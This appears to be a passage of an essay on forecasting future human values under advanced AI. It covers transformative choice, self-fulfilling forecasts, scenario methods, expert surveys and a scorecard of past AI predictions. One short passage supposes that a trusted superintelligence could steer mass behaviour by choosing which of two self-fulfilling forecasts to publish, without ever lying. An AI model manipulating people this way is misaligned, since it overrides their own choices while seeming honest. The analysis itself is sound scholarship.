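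The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests that people should treat the value of an unknown experience like any other uncertain quantity. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that life as an upload would be 10 units better than their present life and a 40% chance that it would be 5 units worse. The expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5, or 4 units, so they should upload if nothing else matters. This solves the formal problem of how to choose without knowing what an experience will be like, but the method still needs probabilities. Surveys of parents can supply rough ones for the decision to have a child, whereas the 60% for uploading would be a guess.

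Paul allows that people sometimes know enough to decide without having the experience, as when they decide against being eaten by sharks. She also suggests that people can choose a transformative experience for a different reason, to discover what it is like and who they will become. Someone curious enough might upload for that reason, though someone content with their present self might refuse.

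Paul's argument limits what people can know about their own future lives, but it is a much smaller obstacle to predicting what they will choose. Demographers make useful short-term forecasts of births by counting past choices, even though most people who have a first child couldn't have known what it would be like. Similarly, if a few thousand people had uploaded themselves, researchers could begin to forecast how many others would follow, even if no one who hadn't uploaded could understand what the uploads said. The choices of the first people to upload would be much harder to predict.

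### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike planets, people can read predictions about themselves and act on them. Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek myth in which a king abandons his baby son, Oedipus, because of a prophecy, and so sets off the events that fulfil it. The sociologist Robert Merton's standard example, from 1948, is a sound bank that fails because a rumour of its failure leads everyone to withdraw their money.

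Jordan (1963) notes in *Philosophy and Ideology* that Marx knew ideas can prepare the way for social change. But a belief about the future can affect events without coming true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Austrian Marxists of the 1930s in effect welcomed fascism, because in their theory it was a necessary step towards the collapse of capitalism. Their prediction discouraged them from resisting, and the revolution they expected never came.

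In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. A forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a number that remains correct after they have heard it. The number might be, for example, the percentage of people who will have a brain implant within ten years.

| How people react | Forecasts that come true |
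|---|---|
| Implants lose their appeal as they become common. The share who get one is 80% minus six-tenths of the forecast. | 50% |
| One in ten will get an implant in any case, one in ten never will, and the rest do what the forecast says most people will do. | 10% and 90% |
| Nine in ten want an implant, but if the forecast is 50% or more, the government bans them and only one in ten gets one illegally. | None |

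In the top row, a forecast of 80% would put so many people off that only 32% got implants, but a forecast of 50% would be right because it would lower the share from 80% to 50%. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that at least one correct public forecast exists if people's reaction varies continuously with the number they hear. The bottom row has no correct public forecast because the ban makes the reaction change abruptly. A private forecast of 90% would still be correct there, as long as no one published a high forecast.

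The proposals of 2026 to limit or ban superintelligence resemble the bottom row, because their supporters act partly on forecasts of what will happen if nobody does. Vinge expected such efforts to fail. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the singularity, because a law against it would merely ensure that somebody else got there first. Officials who believe this have less reason to pass a law, so his prediction could help make itself true, though the competition he had in mind would exist whether or not anyone read him. He also thought that people could still influence how the change begins, though, as with starting an avalanche, they might not know which nudge is the right one.

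People who warn of a disaster usually hope to prevent it, but if it is prevented, critics may say that the danger was imaginary. Forecasters can avoid this by stating the condition. The forecast "machines will take over government unless people stop them" can still be true if people do stop them. But it is then hard to test, because nobody sees what would have happened without the warning.

A forecaster has the most power in the middle row of the table, where forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate, because whichever one a trusted forecaster publishes will come true. If people came to trust a superintelligence's forecasts because they had always been right, it could decide whether most people had implants by choosing which of the two to publish. It could do this without lying or ever making a wrong forecast.

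## Scenario methods for studying future values

Since the late 2000s, philosophers of technology have worked out methods for describing several ways people's values might change. A writer who describes several futures doesn't need to know which will happen, and has less power to influence the outcome than a trusted forecaster, who can push people towards a prediction by publishing it. The early work was mostly about nanotechnology and medicine, and some later writers have turned to advanced AI.

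### Technomoral scenarios

Experts who assess a technology before it reaches the public usually look for effects they can measure, such as pollution or injuries. In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010) also wanted to anticipate "soft impacts", such as changes in people's responsibilities, moral norms and identities. A project page of 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, lists three common faults in earlier scenarios: they relied on technologists and dealt with moral questions haphazardly, they described societies in which nobody disagreed, and they assumed that technology would not change moral beliefs. For example, a scenario set in 2050 might include brain implants but assume that people still held the opinions of 2010.

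Past cases show why that last assumption is unsafe. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors studied the early pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death, and argued that moral uncertainty helps explain why new technologies disrupt morality. Ventilators, for example, could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working. Doctors and families then had to decide, without guidance from the old rules, whether they still owed that body what they owe a living patient.

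Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, explains the method of Boenink and colleagues in three steps:

1. Describe the technology and the present moral landscape, meaning the beliefs, practices and regulations that bear on it.
2. Work out which controversies it could cause. The writers start from the promises people make for the technology, add the likely objections, and follow the replies and counter-replies. They take these from a catalogue of arguments that people have used in earlier disputes about technology.
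3. Judge which resolution of the dispute is most plausible, and describe the moral landscape that would result.

The second step works only if future disputes resemble past ones. *Exploring techno-moral change* (2009), which presents an earlier version of the method, describes the recurring arguments as a "grammar" of ethical discussion. For example, someone objects that a device is unnatural, and someone else answers that people once thought the same of vaccination. Disputes about ordinary inventions will probably keep following this pattern. If superintelligent machines joined the debate, they might make arguments that have not appeared in past disputes.

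Boenink and colleagues tried the method on medical experiments with human beings, in a scenario set in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030. Brey objects that such scenarios describe the disputes people are likely to have, not the ones they ought to have. People can miss important problems hidden inside complicated machines, or quarrel over a misunderstanding. The objection matters if the aim is to decide whether a technology is good, but describing likely disputes is an advantage when forecasting what people will value, because people also change their values for bad reasons.

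The third step is the weak point for a forecaster. Picking the most plausible resolution means making a single prediction again, and the steps include no rule for picking it. Writers can partly avoid this by describing several resolutions, as recommended in the 2009 version. The method has lasted, and Bhalla and colleagues (2025) include it among the existing frameworks for assessing new technologies.

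### Danaher's space of possible values

The philosopher John Danaher (2021), in *Axiological Futurism*, noticed that people who expect enormous technological change often assume that human values will stay roughly as they are. He proposed a systematic study of how values could change. An axiology is a theory of what is good and bad, and Danaher divides it into four parts:

- a list of goods and bads
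- the beings who count morally
- the relations among these, such as which goods matter most and which are only means to others
- the attitude people should take to the goods, for example whether to maximize them or protect them.

The space of possible values is the set of all possible combinations of what people count as good, how they rank those goods, and which beings they include in their moral concern. A society moves through this space when any of the three changes. The abolition of slavery extended moral concern to more people, and the rise of fascism restricted it to fewer.

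The range of possible value systems is vast. Danaher mentions ten goods as examples, from pleasure and friendship to money and food. People could rank these ten in 3,628,800 ways, and they could also differ over whose pleasure or friendship counts. He therefore looks for evidence about which combinations of values people could live by and what moves them from one to another. Some evidence comes from comparing cultures. Buddhist communities usually play down the individual self and righteous anger, while Western liberal ones value both. Other evidence comes from psychology, where one theory finds five or six basic dimensions in everyone's moral thinking. If that is right, it limits how far values can vary, at least while people keep their present brains. Experiments also help, though each covers a narrow question. In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people judged whom a self-driving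 car should sacrifice in an accident, but the experiment did not measure what they want from life.

Danaher relies most on the historian Ian Morris, who argued that values depend on how a society gets its energy. Foragers share because their food supply is uncertain, and they are fairly equal. Farmers before mechanization needed hard manual labour and passed land down through families, so they justified inequality and prized female chastity. Societies that burn fossil fuels favour political equality and tolerate little violence. Danaher keeps the idea that values follow what a society depends on, but he replaces energy with intelligence, the capacity to solve problems. His model has three ideal types.

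| Intelligence the society relies on | Technologies that favour it | Values that go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Tools, personal enhancement | Self-reliance, freedom, responsibility |
| Collective | Communication networks | Cohesion, solidarity, common ownership |
| Artificial | AI and robots | Leisure, pleasure, play, abundance |

He draws them as the corners of a triangle and places real societies inside it. He thinks that for most of history societies moved between the individual and collective corners, and that AI has only recently added the third.

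Danaher admits that the model is too simple and considers only one technological cause. The triangle is also built on the assumption that AI competes with human intelligence rather than strengthening it, and whether this is true is one of the main things a forecaster would want to find out. A point inside the triangle shows only relative weight, so a society that moves towards the artificial corner must move away from at least one of the others. But an AI tutor could make a pupil more self-reliant, and an AI translator could help a group to cooperate.

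### Danaher's answers to four objections

Critics can object that this work is speculative and that futurists have a poor record. Danaher agrees that nobody can predict which values will prevail, and he thinks Popper's arguments apply to his own subject. He aims instead at "informed speculation" that helps people prepare for several outcomes. This is a fair answer to the charge of false precision, but a map of every possibility would not help anyone prepare.

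A deeper objection is that people can't imagine their way out of their own moral outlook. Readers who accept dragons in a novel often refuse to accept that cruelty is right in the novel's world, which philosophers call imaginative resistance. Danaher replies that someone studying values can understand a foreign morality without accepting it, just as historians of science can understand the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released, without believing in it. The comparison is limited because historians can read what the phlogiston chemists wrote, but people who will live with superintelligence haven't yet written about their values. Danaher also suggests taking a present value to its logical extreme, such as imagining that people cared equally about every creature that can feel. This seems a good way to find future values that descend from ours, but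 it won't find other future values.

Danaher accepts that the idea is old. The writer David Brin described a society without privacy in 1998, and in 2016 the historian Yuval Noah Harari imagined a religion that valued data above everything. But Danaher says that such writers usually follow one technology or one favourite theory, whereas he wants to examine many together. It is not yet clear whether this wider search will find more. The forum post *Predicting what future people value* recommends axiological futurism for a world with human-level AI and claims that the field has already made significant progress. When a reader asked what progress, the post's author named work by Hanson and Bostrom on how competition selects values, and conceded that it had produced important considerations rather than successful predictions.

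Describing future values can help to bring them about or prevent them. Danaher answers that every study of the future has this problem, and hopes that presenting a wider range of futures will make people's reactions less hasty. This is plausible as long as the writer describes all the futures with equal care, because giving one of them three pages and the rest a line each in effect recommends it.

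### Hopster's test for realistic possibilities

Danaher excludes some values as too implausible to consider. His example is a world in which the only good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. He doesn't give a general rule for such exclusions. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster tries to supply one in *Future value change* (2022).

For Hopster, a real possibility is anything that could still develop from the state of the world at a given moment. Nobody knows that state completely, so forecasters have to work with realistic possibilities, which meet two conditions: nothing we know rules them out, and something we know positively supports them. The support might be a precedent or a well-understood mechanism that would bring the change about. Knee-scratching meets the first condition but not the second.

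Hopster also thinks Danaher leans too heavily on the goods that philosophers already recognize. He infers from past changes that values can appear, change their meaning and fade. Sustainability became a clear and widely shared value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and it doesn't reduce to any of Danaher's ten goods. Privacy used to be mainly physical and now concerns information as well. Chastity has lost much of its moral importance in Western countries since the 1960s. In England, people treated birth outside marriage as a serious moral matter until the early twentieth century, and now hardly anyone does. Hopster advises forecasters to ask which problems societies will face, because moral norms often develop as answers to the problems of living together.

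We can try the test on his own examples by applying it at earlier dates. A forecaster in 1950 knew that rules about chastity had helped families to control inheritance and avoid children whom nobody would support. A reliable contraceptive would remove part of the reason for those rules, so the decline of chastity would have passed the test as a realistic possibility. Sustainability would have been harder to foresee in 1900. German foresters had long had a word for cutting no more wood than grows back, but extending the idea from forests to the whole economy took imagination. A value with no precursor would fail the test until it appeared. The test is therefore useful for ruling out idle possibilities, but it tends to miss surprising ones.

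Hopster thinks it is acceptable to judge a possibility realistic without giving it a probability, and he supports this with an example from climate science. In 2014 the UN's climate panel judged a breakdown of the Gulf Stream this century highly unlikely. Hopster would still count it as realistic, and the harm would be great enough to plan for. Some climate researchers now write "storylines", consistent accounts of how a harmful event could unfold, with no probability attached. Hopster recommends that people who study values for practical purposes do the same, first asking which changes would do the most damage and then whether those changes are realistic.

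*Gradual Disempowerment* comes close to such a storyline for advanced AI. Its mechanism is that institutions stop needing people, and its precedent is states that live on oil revenue. It is more about power than values, but a culture that no longer depended on people could come to promote values that few people had chosen.

### Nordmann's objection and Roache's reply

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argues that much writing about future technology misuses conditional sentences. The sentence starts with something that might be possible one day and ends with a consequence that demands attention now, by which point readers have forgotten the "if". He gives the example of immortality. It is true that if doctors could stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But when the "if" is dropped, anyone who doubts that research can make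 people immortal is treated as already an accomplice to murder.

Extending a trend is one way to drop the "if" from a claim about the future. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words with signals from their brains. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the minutes, it might match natural speech by 2020 at "a similar rate of progress", but that phrase is ambiguous. Speech, at about 150 words a minute, is some 180 times faster than the 2006 speed. If the speed multiplied by 20 every four years, it would match speech around 2013. If it rose by the same amount each year, it would reach only about 22 letters a minute in 2020.

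Nordmann also regards ethical concern as a scarce resource. People who worry about mind-reading machines may overlook deep-brain stimulation, which already alters patients' moods. He contrasts such debates with climate policy, where people first made sure that the warming was real. He still thinks we can learn a lot about ourselves from imaginary cases, such as by asking what body and mind we would choose, provided that we don't mistake this for foresight.

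The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation is the wrong thing to criticize. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, reports her argument that speculation can motivate important ethical projects and that some problems that look pressing today matter less than future ones. In her view, people should work on whatever is most valuable, whether or not it is current. Rueda adds that a headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer a year from now.

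Roache is right that a problem doesn't become more important by happening now. An unlikely harm can also deserve more attention than a certain one. A 1% chance of a disaster for a billion people means ten million expected victims, which is worse than certain harm to one million. But this comparison depends on the probability. If the true figure is 0.001%, the expected number falls to 10,000, and the certain harm should take priority. Nobody can tell which figure is right for a technology that exists only in imagination, so Nordmann is still right to demand evidence. Hopster's test partly meets that demand, because it requires support for a possibility but not an estimate of its probability.

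Nordmann's scepticism about AI has aged badly. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that picturing 2050 without human-level AI requires a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann took this as an example of how writers inflate a possibility merely because nobody can rule it out. Twenty years later, AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems, and the alternative deserved consideration. Nordmann could still object that the passage he quoted offered no evidence, but ethicists who followed his advice to wait for the technology would have had very little time to think about it.

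Rueda recommends matching the method to the purpose. Thought experiments suit theoretical questions, but for policy he prefers methods in which ethicists work with scientists and describe futures that could develop from known technology.

### If machines do everything better, will people value competence less?

A forecaster might predict that people will care less about personal competence, the ability to do useful things well oneself, if machines come to do everything better than they do. Danaher would call this a change of ranking, in which competence falls below goods such as pleasure or friendship.

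The technomoral method starts from present morality. People take pride in good work and feel ashamed of a botched job. Schools grade pupils on what they can do alone, and the law requires surgeons to prove their skill. If machines did such work better than people, their supporters would say that a patient deserves the best surgeon, even if it is a machine. Critics would say that people without these skills would be helpless when the machines failed. Supporters would answer that few people today can light a fire without matches or a lighter. Critics would reply that many firms sell matches, while two or three might own all the machines. The dispute could end with a trained minority who practise for emergencies. Or schools might go on teaching unaided skills to everyone for the pupils' own good, as they now teach sport to pupils who won't need it for work.

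At the artificial corner of Danaher's triangle, machines do the important thinking and human intelligence loses value. Hopster's account of norms suggests why. We blame incompetent builders partly because their houses fall on people, and that reason for blame would disappear if machines built all the houses. The kind of machine matters, though. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* draws on the philosopher Don Ihde, who described how technologies come between people and the world, in some cases by extending the body. A machine that plays music by itself might give people a reason to value musical skill less, but a better violin would not, because it extends the musician's skill.

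Offices once employed people to calculate all day, and clerks took pride in beautiful handwriting. Machines took over both jobs, and today an educated adult can admit to illegible writing without embarrassment. But these people's successors took pride in other skills, such as programming, and machines have not yet overtaken every skill at once. European aristocrats may be a closer comparison, since servants did nearly all their practical work. Many of them looked down on useful trades but still admired good riding, fencing and conversation, which suggests that people who don't need to be useful find other things to be good at.

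However, people sometimes go on valuing a human skill after machines surpass it. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still study the game for years and admire its champions. Cars are faster than any sprinter, but crowds still watch sprinters. In these cases, people care that a human being did it. Bostrom allows for such activities in *Deep Utopia*. Chess and sprinting may be special, though, because hardly anyone ever valued them for their products. They are weak evidence about whether people would keep admiring competent accountants.

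Another mechanism works in the opposite direction. As long as people want to control machines, they need somebody who can tell whether the machines are doing well, and they have reason to respect that ability. This mechanism would weaken if the machines' work became too hard for any human to check.

The evidence therefore supports two possibilities. People may come to value competence much less as a means, both at work and in their duties to others. They may also continue to value it as an achievement, perhaps more than now, since they would have more time for it. The known mechanism explains only part of the broader prediction that people will stop caring whether they are good at anything, and the example of the aristocrats is evidence against the rest. None of these possibilities comes with a probability estimate, and all of them depend on a condition that has not been met. A school that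 stopped teaching arithmetic because of them would be making the mistake that Nordmann describes.

Researchers could test the mechanism without waiting for superintelligence. They could compare how admiration changed for skills in which machines overtook people decades ago and for similar skills that machines had not yet mastered. If admiration fell no further for the first group than for the second, the prediction would lose its main support. The conditional forecast would fail if machines did everything better for a generation and people still ranked competence as high as before. To find that out, researchers would have to survey people while they still need their skills and ask the same questions again after that generation. The questions would cover how much parents want their children to be capable, how many hours adults practise skills that nobody pays them for, and whether people are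 ashamed of bad work.

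## Expert opinion and the record of earlier predictions

Pollsters ask experts which futures are likely, whereas a scenario writer can describe several without judging their likelihood. Anyone can check an expert's forecast once its date has passed.

### Twelve human traits by 2035

For *Being Human in 2035*, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked technology experts between December 2024 and February 2025 how AI would change human beings over the next decade. Of those who answered, 38% expected "deep and meaningful change" in people's capacities and behaviour by 2035, 23% expected revolutionary change, and 8% expected minor change or none. Half thought the changes would be about equally good and bad, while 23% expected mostly bad changes and 16% mostly good ones.

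The experts also judged twelve traits separately. In July 2025 the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 1,005 US adults about the same traits. The table shows the share of each group that expected more negative than positive change, then the share that expected the reverse.

| Trait | Experts: worse / better | US adults: worse / better |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking deeply about complex ideas | 50% / 21% | 53% / 14% |
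| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% / 14% | 55% / 9% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48% / 16% | 43% / 17% |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48% / 10% | 41% / 9% |
| Mental well-being | 45% / 14% | 42% / 12% |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 45% / 12% | 49% / 8% |
| Ability to act independently | 44% / 29% | 49% / 11% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% / 18% | 42% / 9% |
| Thinking about one's own thinking | 36% / 27% | 53% / 10% |
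| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% / 42% | 38% / 24% |
| Decisions and problem-solving | 30% / 40% | 48% / 16% |
| Innovation and creativity | 30% / 39% | 45% / 17% |

The experts leaned negative on nine traits and positive on three, while the public leaned negative on all twelve. The Imagining the Digital Future Center describes the nine as areas where experts predicted mostly negative change, but no more than half of the experts predicted negative change on any of them. About 255 people answered each question, so the nine-point lead for "worse" on thinking about one's own thinking is about 23 people.

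Elon University's *Poll* found that the public was considerably more pessimistic than the experts about learning, creativity, problem-solving and thinking about one's own thinking. A slightly smaller share of the public than of the experts expected harm to confidence, shared values and well-being, probably because more of the public said they didn't know. Overall, 52% of the public expected deep or revolutionary change, a smaller majority than among the experts.

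The centre had emailed more than 2,000 experts, many of whom it knew from earlier studies, and encouraged them to pass the link on. Only 301 people answered at least one question, so at most 15% of those invited took part. Nobody knows what the others think, and people who believe AI will transform human life have more reason to write answers. The 61% figure therefore describes the respondents, not experts in general.

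The public poll is much better in this respect. The polling firm SSRS recruits its panel mainly by drawing random addresses from a US Postal Service list, and it weights the answers to match the adult population. With 1,005 respondents, the margin of error is 3.5 percentage points after accounting for the weighting. The poll is therefore good evidence of what Americans believed in July 2025, but randomly chosen Americans have no special knowledge of what 2035 will be like.

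The experts and the public answered slightly different questions, although the Imagining the Digital Future Center calls the questions identical. In the question about overall effect, the experts' version referred to "AI and related technologies" and the public's to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Neither questionnaire mentioned superintelligence, so a respondent could expect deep change by 2035 while imagining only a better chatbot.

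It will also be hard to tell in 2035 who was right, because there is no unit for measuring "more negative change than positive". Researchers could give the same empathy test now and in 2035, but they would still have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of politics, ageing and everything else that happened in between. Some traits, such as independence, would be especially hard to measure. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, many of the experts think AI will make people feel in control while it steers their decisions to suit somebody else. If they are right, asking people how independent they feel would overstate their independence.

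Nearly 200 of the experts also wrote essays, and the reasons they gave are more informative than the percentages. Nell Watson, an AI ethics specialist, predicted companions so well fitted to each person's needs that they might overshadow human relationships, which require compromise and effort. The investor Esther Dyson thought the deepest human motive was the need to be needed by other people. If she is right, a companion that asks nothing of people would lack what they most want, and might be less attractive than Watson predicted.

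### The Elon surveys of 2026

For the next edition, the centre invited more than 4,000 experts, and fewer than 10% (386) replied. Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, report that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger part in people's lives within ten years, and that 56% thought AI would then influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. They also report that 45% expected people to show only a little resilience or none, while about half were more hopeful. Respondents split almost evenly among expecting people to be mostly satisfied with AI, mostly dissatisfied, or equally both.

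These numbers can't show whether experts became more worried after 2025, because both the questions and the respondents changed. Some of the individual predictions are easier to check. Greg Sherwin, a technology consultant, expects birth rates to keep falling as digital substitutes replace relationships. Governments already count births, so the predicted decline can be checked. The forecaster Paul Saffo expects people to lose solitude because they will choose to always have an AI to talk to. Researchers could test that with time diaries, but they would first have to decide whether time spent talking to a chatbot counts as solitude.

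In 2026, nearly two-thirds of US adults told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that AI was likely to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking. Daily users were nevertheless satisfied with what it did for them personally. In another survey in May, 27% of American adults who use the internet reported significant emotional or social interactions with language models. Because that figure describes present behaviour, a later survey could use it as a baseline, which most forecasts for 2035 lack.

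### What AI researchers expect

In the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked for predictions about machines. The 2,778 respondents, surveyed in October 2023, had all published at leading conferences or in leading journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. The forecast moved 13 years in one year, so it can't have been very firm.

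The answers also depended on the wording. When Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance moved to 2116. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could do every job, except those where customers or the law insist on a human.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also describes a "moving horizon", a tendency to predict that human-level AI is about 15 to 25 years away, whenever the prediction is made, though the evidence comes from a small set of predictions. The 2023 forecast of 2047 was 24 years away. In 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected human-level AI by 2050, again 24 years away.

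Few surveys have asked about an intelligence explosion in detail. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of that automation, although they disagreed greatly about when it would happen and how fast. According to the newsletter The Attack Surface, 12 of the 21 who gave a clear answer thought that scaling up present methods would eventually produce AI that matches human AI researchers.

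Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies were. Company researchers see systems that nobody outside has seen, which is a reason to trust them more, but they have also staked their careers on those systems. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten more through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are useful for their arguments, but the proportion holding each view could easily have been different with another 25 people.

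In a newer survey, researchers now disagree even about whether artificial general intelligence already exists. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said it already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Yet 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have believed this while also believing that it already existed or would arrive within five years.

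In the same survey, 26.2% said AI could already improve itself recursively, another 21.4% expected this within two years, and only 5.9% thought superintelligence existed. Those who said AI could already improve itself probably had a weak form of self-improvement in mind. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people still chose the research goals and that no company had achieved the full form, in which AI builds ever more powerful successors with minimal human guidance.

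AI researchers have been surveyed about superintelligence, and Elon University's experts about empathy and purpose, but neither group was asked how superintelligence would affect empathy or purpose.

### How recent forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts for the probabilities of specific events, which makes their forecasts easier to score. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. This happened in September 2026, when OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

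The usual measure of such a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The median expert gave a probability of 60%, which scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter at about 81% and another quarter at 30%, which score 0.04 and 0.49. The median expert correctly thought the event more likely than not, but it happened in about a year, although experts had thought it might not happen by 2040.

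They did worse on a test of hard programming problems. Late in 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader commented that 33% was only five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. That makes the jump less impressive, but the forecast was still five years out. The institute had previously found that both experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on short-term questions) also underestimated progress on three other tests.

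Another group, whose typical member expected human-level AI in 2030, made forecasts for 2025. Taken together, their predictions were about right on test scores and too low on the companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The only change they overestimated was in people's attitudes, specifically how much the public would care about AI.

### Dated predictions about machines

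Long before these panels, several of the best-known writers on superintelligence predicted when it would arrive. Chalmers collected some of their predictions in 2010 and added his own.

| Forecaster | Prediction about machines | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1966) | More likely than not, an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Undecided; true in some fields |
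| Yudkowsky (1996) | A singularity by 2021 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Human-level AI by about 2029 | Undecided; looks likely |
| Chalmers (2010) | It would be surprising to see human-level AI before 2040 | Probably wrong |

Good said only "more probable than not", so a single failure doesn't refute him. If he meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36, a little worse than the coin-flipper's. Yudkowsky got his date by extrapolating the growth of computer hardware. He later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing either the date or the method.

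Vinge also relied on hardware trends. In the abstract of his paper, he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. In the text, he said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He did better than most of his contemporaries, though a 25-year window is easier to hit than a single year. He expected many false starts in developing the software, and he thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

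Vinge's prediction has four years left to come true. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Axios reports, and Elon Musk agrees. But both men sell AI, and machines do not yet surpass people in nearly every field. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees a substantial but less than 50% chance of superintelligence in 2027. The futurist Ramez Naam is more doubtful. He calculates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing so too (Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*).

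Chalmers defines human level by the abilities of an average person, and the leading systems of 2026 are far better than an average person at mathematics, programming and most written work. They complete fewer than half of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, but an average person would fail most of them too. Someone could still argue that these systems fall short of human level because they learn poorly from months of experience, or because robots are clumsy. That is a weak defence of Chalmers's expectation, because the systems have 14 more years to improve.

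His mistake is instructive because he had a good reason for it. He argued that software was the bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. But engineers still train today's systems with a method that was already well known in the 1980s. They needed some new designs, but also far more computing power and data, which the hardware forecasters had correctly expected.

### The scorecards for Kurzweil

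In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. He later reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes, he calculated a success rate of 86%.

In 2013 the researcher Stuart Armstrong organized an independent check of Kurzweil's chapter on 2009. He split the chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. The grades were divided roughly evenly between true and false. Kurzweil had predicted, for example, that people would dictate most of their text to computers by 2009, but nearly everyone still typed.

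Armstrong had 34 volunteers assess 105 statements from Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. They made about 3,000 judgements and graded more than half of the statements plainly false. Kurzweil had expected reliable household robots to be everywhere and business transactions to usually involve a simulated person.

A success rate near half is better than it sounds for 2009, because many of the statements were specific and would have seemed unlikely in 1999. But the method has weaknesses. The volunteers were self-selected, and an idea split into five statements counts five times. Armstrong also didn't compare Kurzweil with anyone else who had made as many predictions. Still, Kurzweil's own score of 86% for the same year is much higher than the volunteers' score, which is a good reason to have other people assess a forecaster's predictions.

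### Dated predictions about people

The same writers predicted much less about human beings, and what they did predict is harder to score.

| Forecaster | Prediction about people | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Human survival depends on building the machine early. | Too vague to score |
| Vinge | The human era ends soon after superhuman intelligence arrives. | Condition not met |
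| Vinge | Automation takes over higher and higher levels of work. | Under way |
| Vinge | Amplifying human intelligence is probably easier than building AI. | Wrong for brain implants |
| Kurzweil | By 2019 people are beginning to have relationships with artificial personalities. | Right, though easy to satisfy |

I. J. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. People have survived for sixty years without one, but Good didn't say how soon it had to be built.

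Vinge expected an ever smaller elite to do the truly productive work. There are signs of this in the companies closest to AI. Among new employees at the 15 largest technology firms, the share with at most one year of experience was 15% in both 2019 and 2023 but about 7% in late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its forecasters attributed the drop to AI and others to the wider economy. The median expert expected the share to stay near its present level until 2040 rather than keep falling.

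Kurzweil's forecast about relationships was more accurate than most of his forecasts for 2019. He wrote that people would be "beginning to" use automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. The companion app Replika had been available for two years by then, and Elon's figure of 27% shows how common such attachments have since become. His wording helped him, since a few thousand users would have been enough to make the forecast true. But he predicted a change in behaviour that few people took seriously in 1999, and he got its direction right.

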